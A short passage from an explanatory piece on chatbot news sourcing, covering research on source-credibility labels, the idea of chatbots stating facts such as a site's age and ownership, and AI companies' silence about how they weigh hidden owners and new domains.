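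There is less evidence that people act on labels. Kevin Aslett and colleagues ran a randomised trial of NewsGuard's extension in the United States in 2020, before chatbots were common, and found no measurable improvement, on average, in the quality of the news people read. Ge and colleagues gave four language researchers fact-checking questions with and without information about the sources. The four participants' accuracy was 50.3 percent with expert ratings and 49.5 percent without. With only four people and 20 claims, the test could have missed a substantial benefit.

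Stating facts about a site might be easier to defend than giving it a score. A chatbot could have told Alaskan voters in September that the Alaska Independent was 17 weeks old and belonged to American Independent Media. It could also have given the Juneau Independent's age and its editor's name. Stating these facts wouldn't penalise an honest site for being new, though users might still overlook them.

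AI companies said little in 2026 about how their chatbots choose news sources. In their replies to NPR about the Kalamazoo Beacon's network, OpenAI and Google didn't explain how much a hidden owner or a five-week-old domain counts against a site. Both companies sit on C2PA's steering committee, along with Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also add credentials to the content their own AI tools generate. These credentials help people recognise AI-generated material, but adding them doesn't commit a company to having its chatbot check who published the pages it cites.
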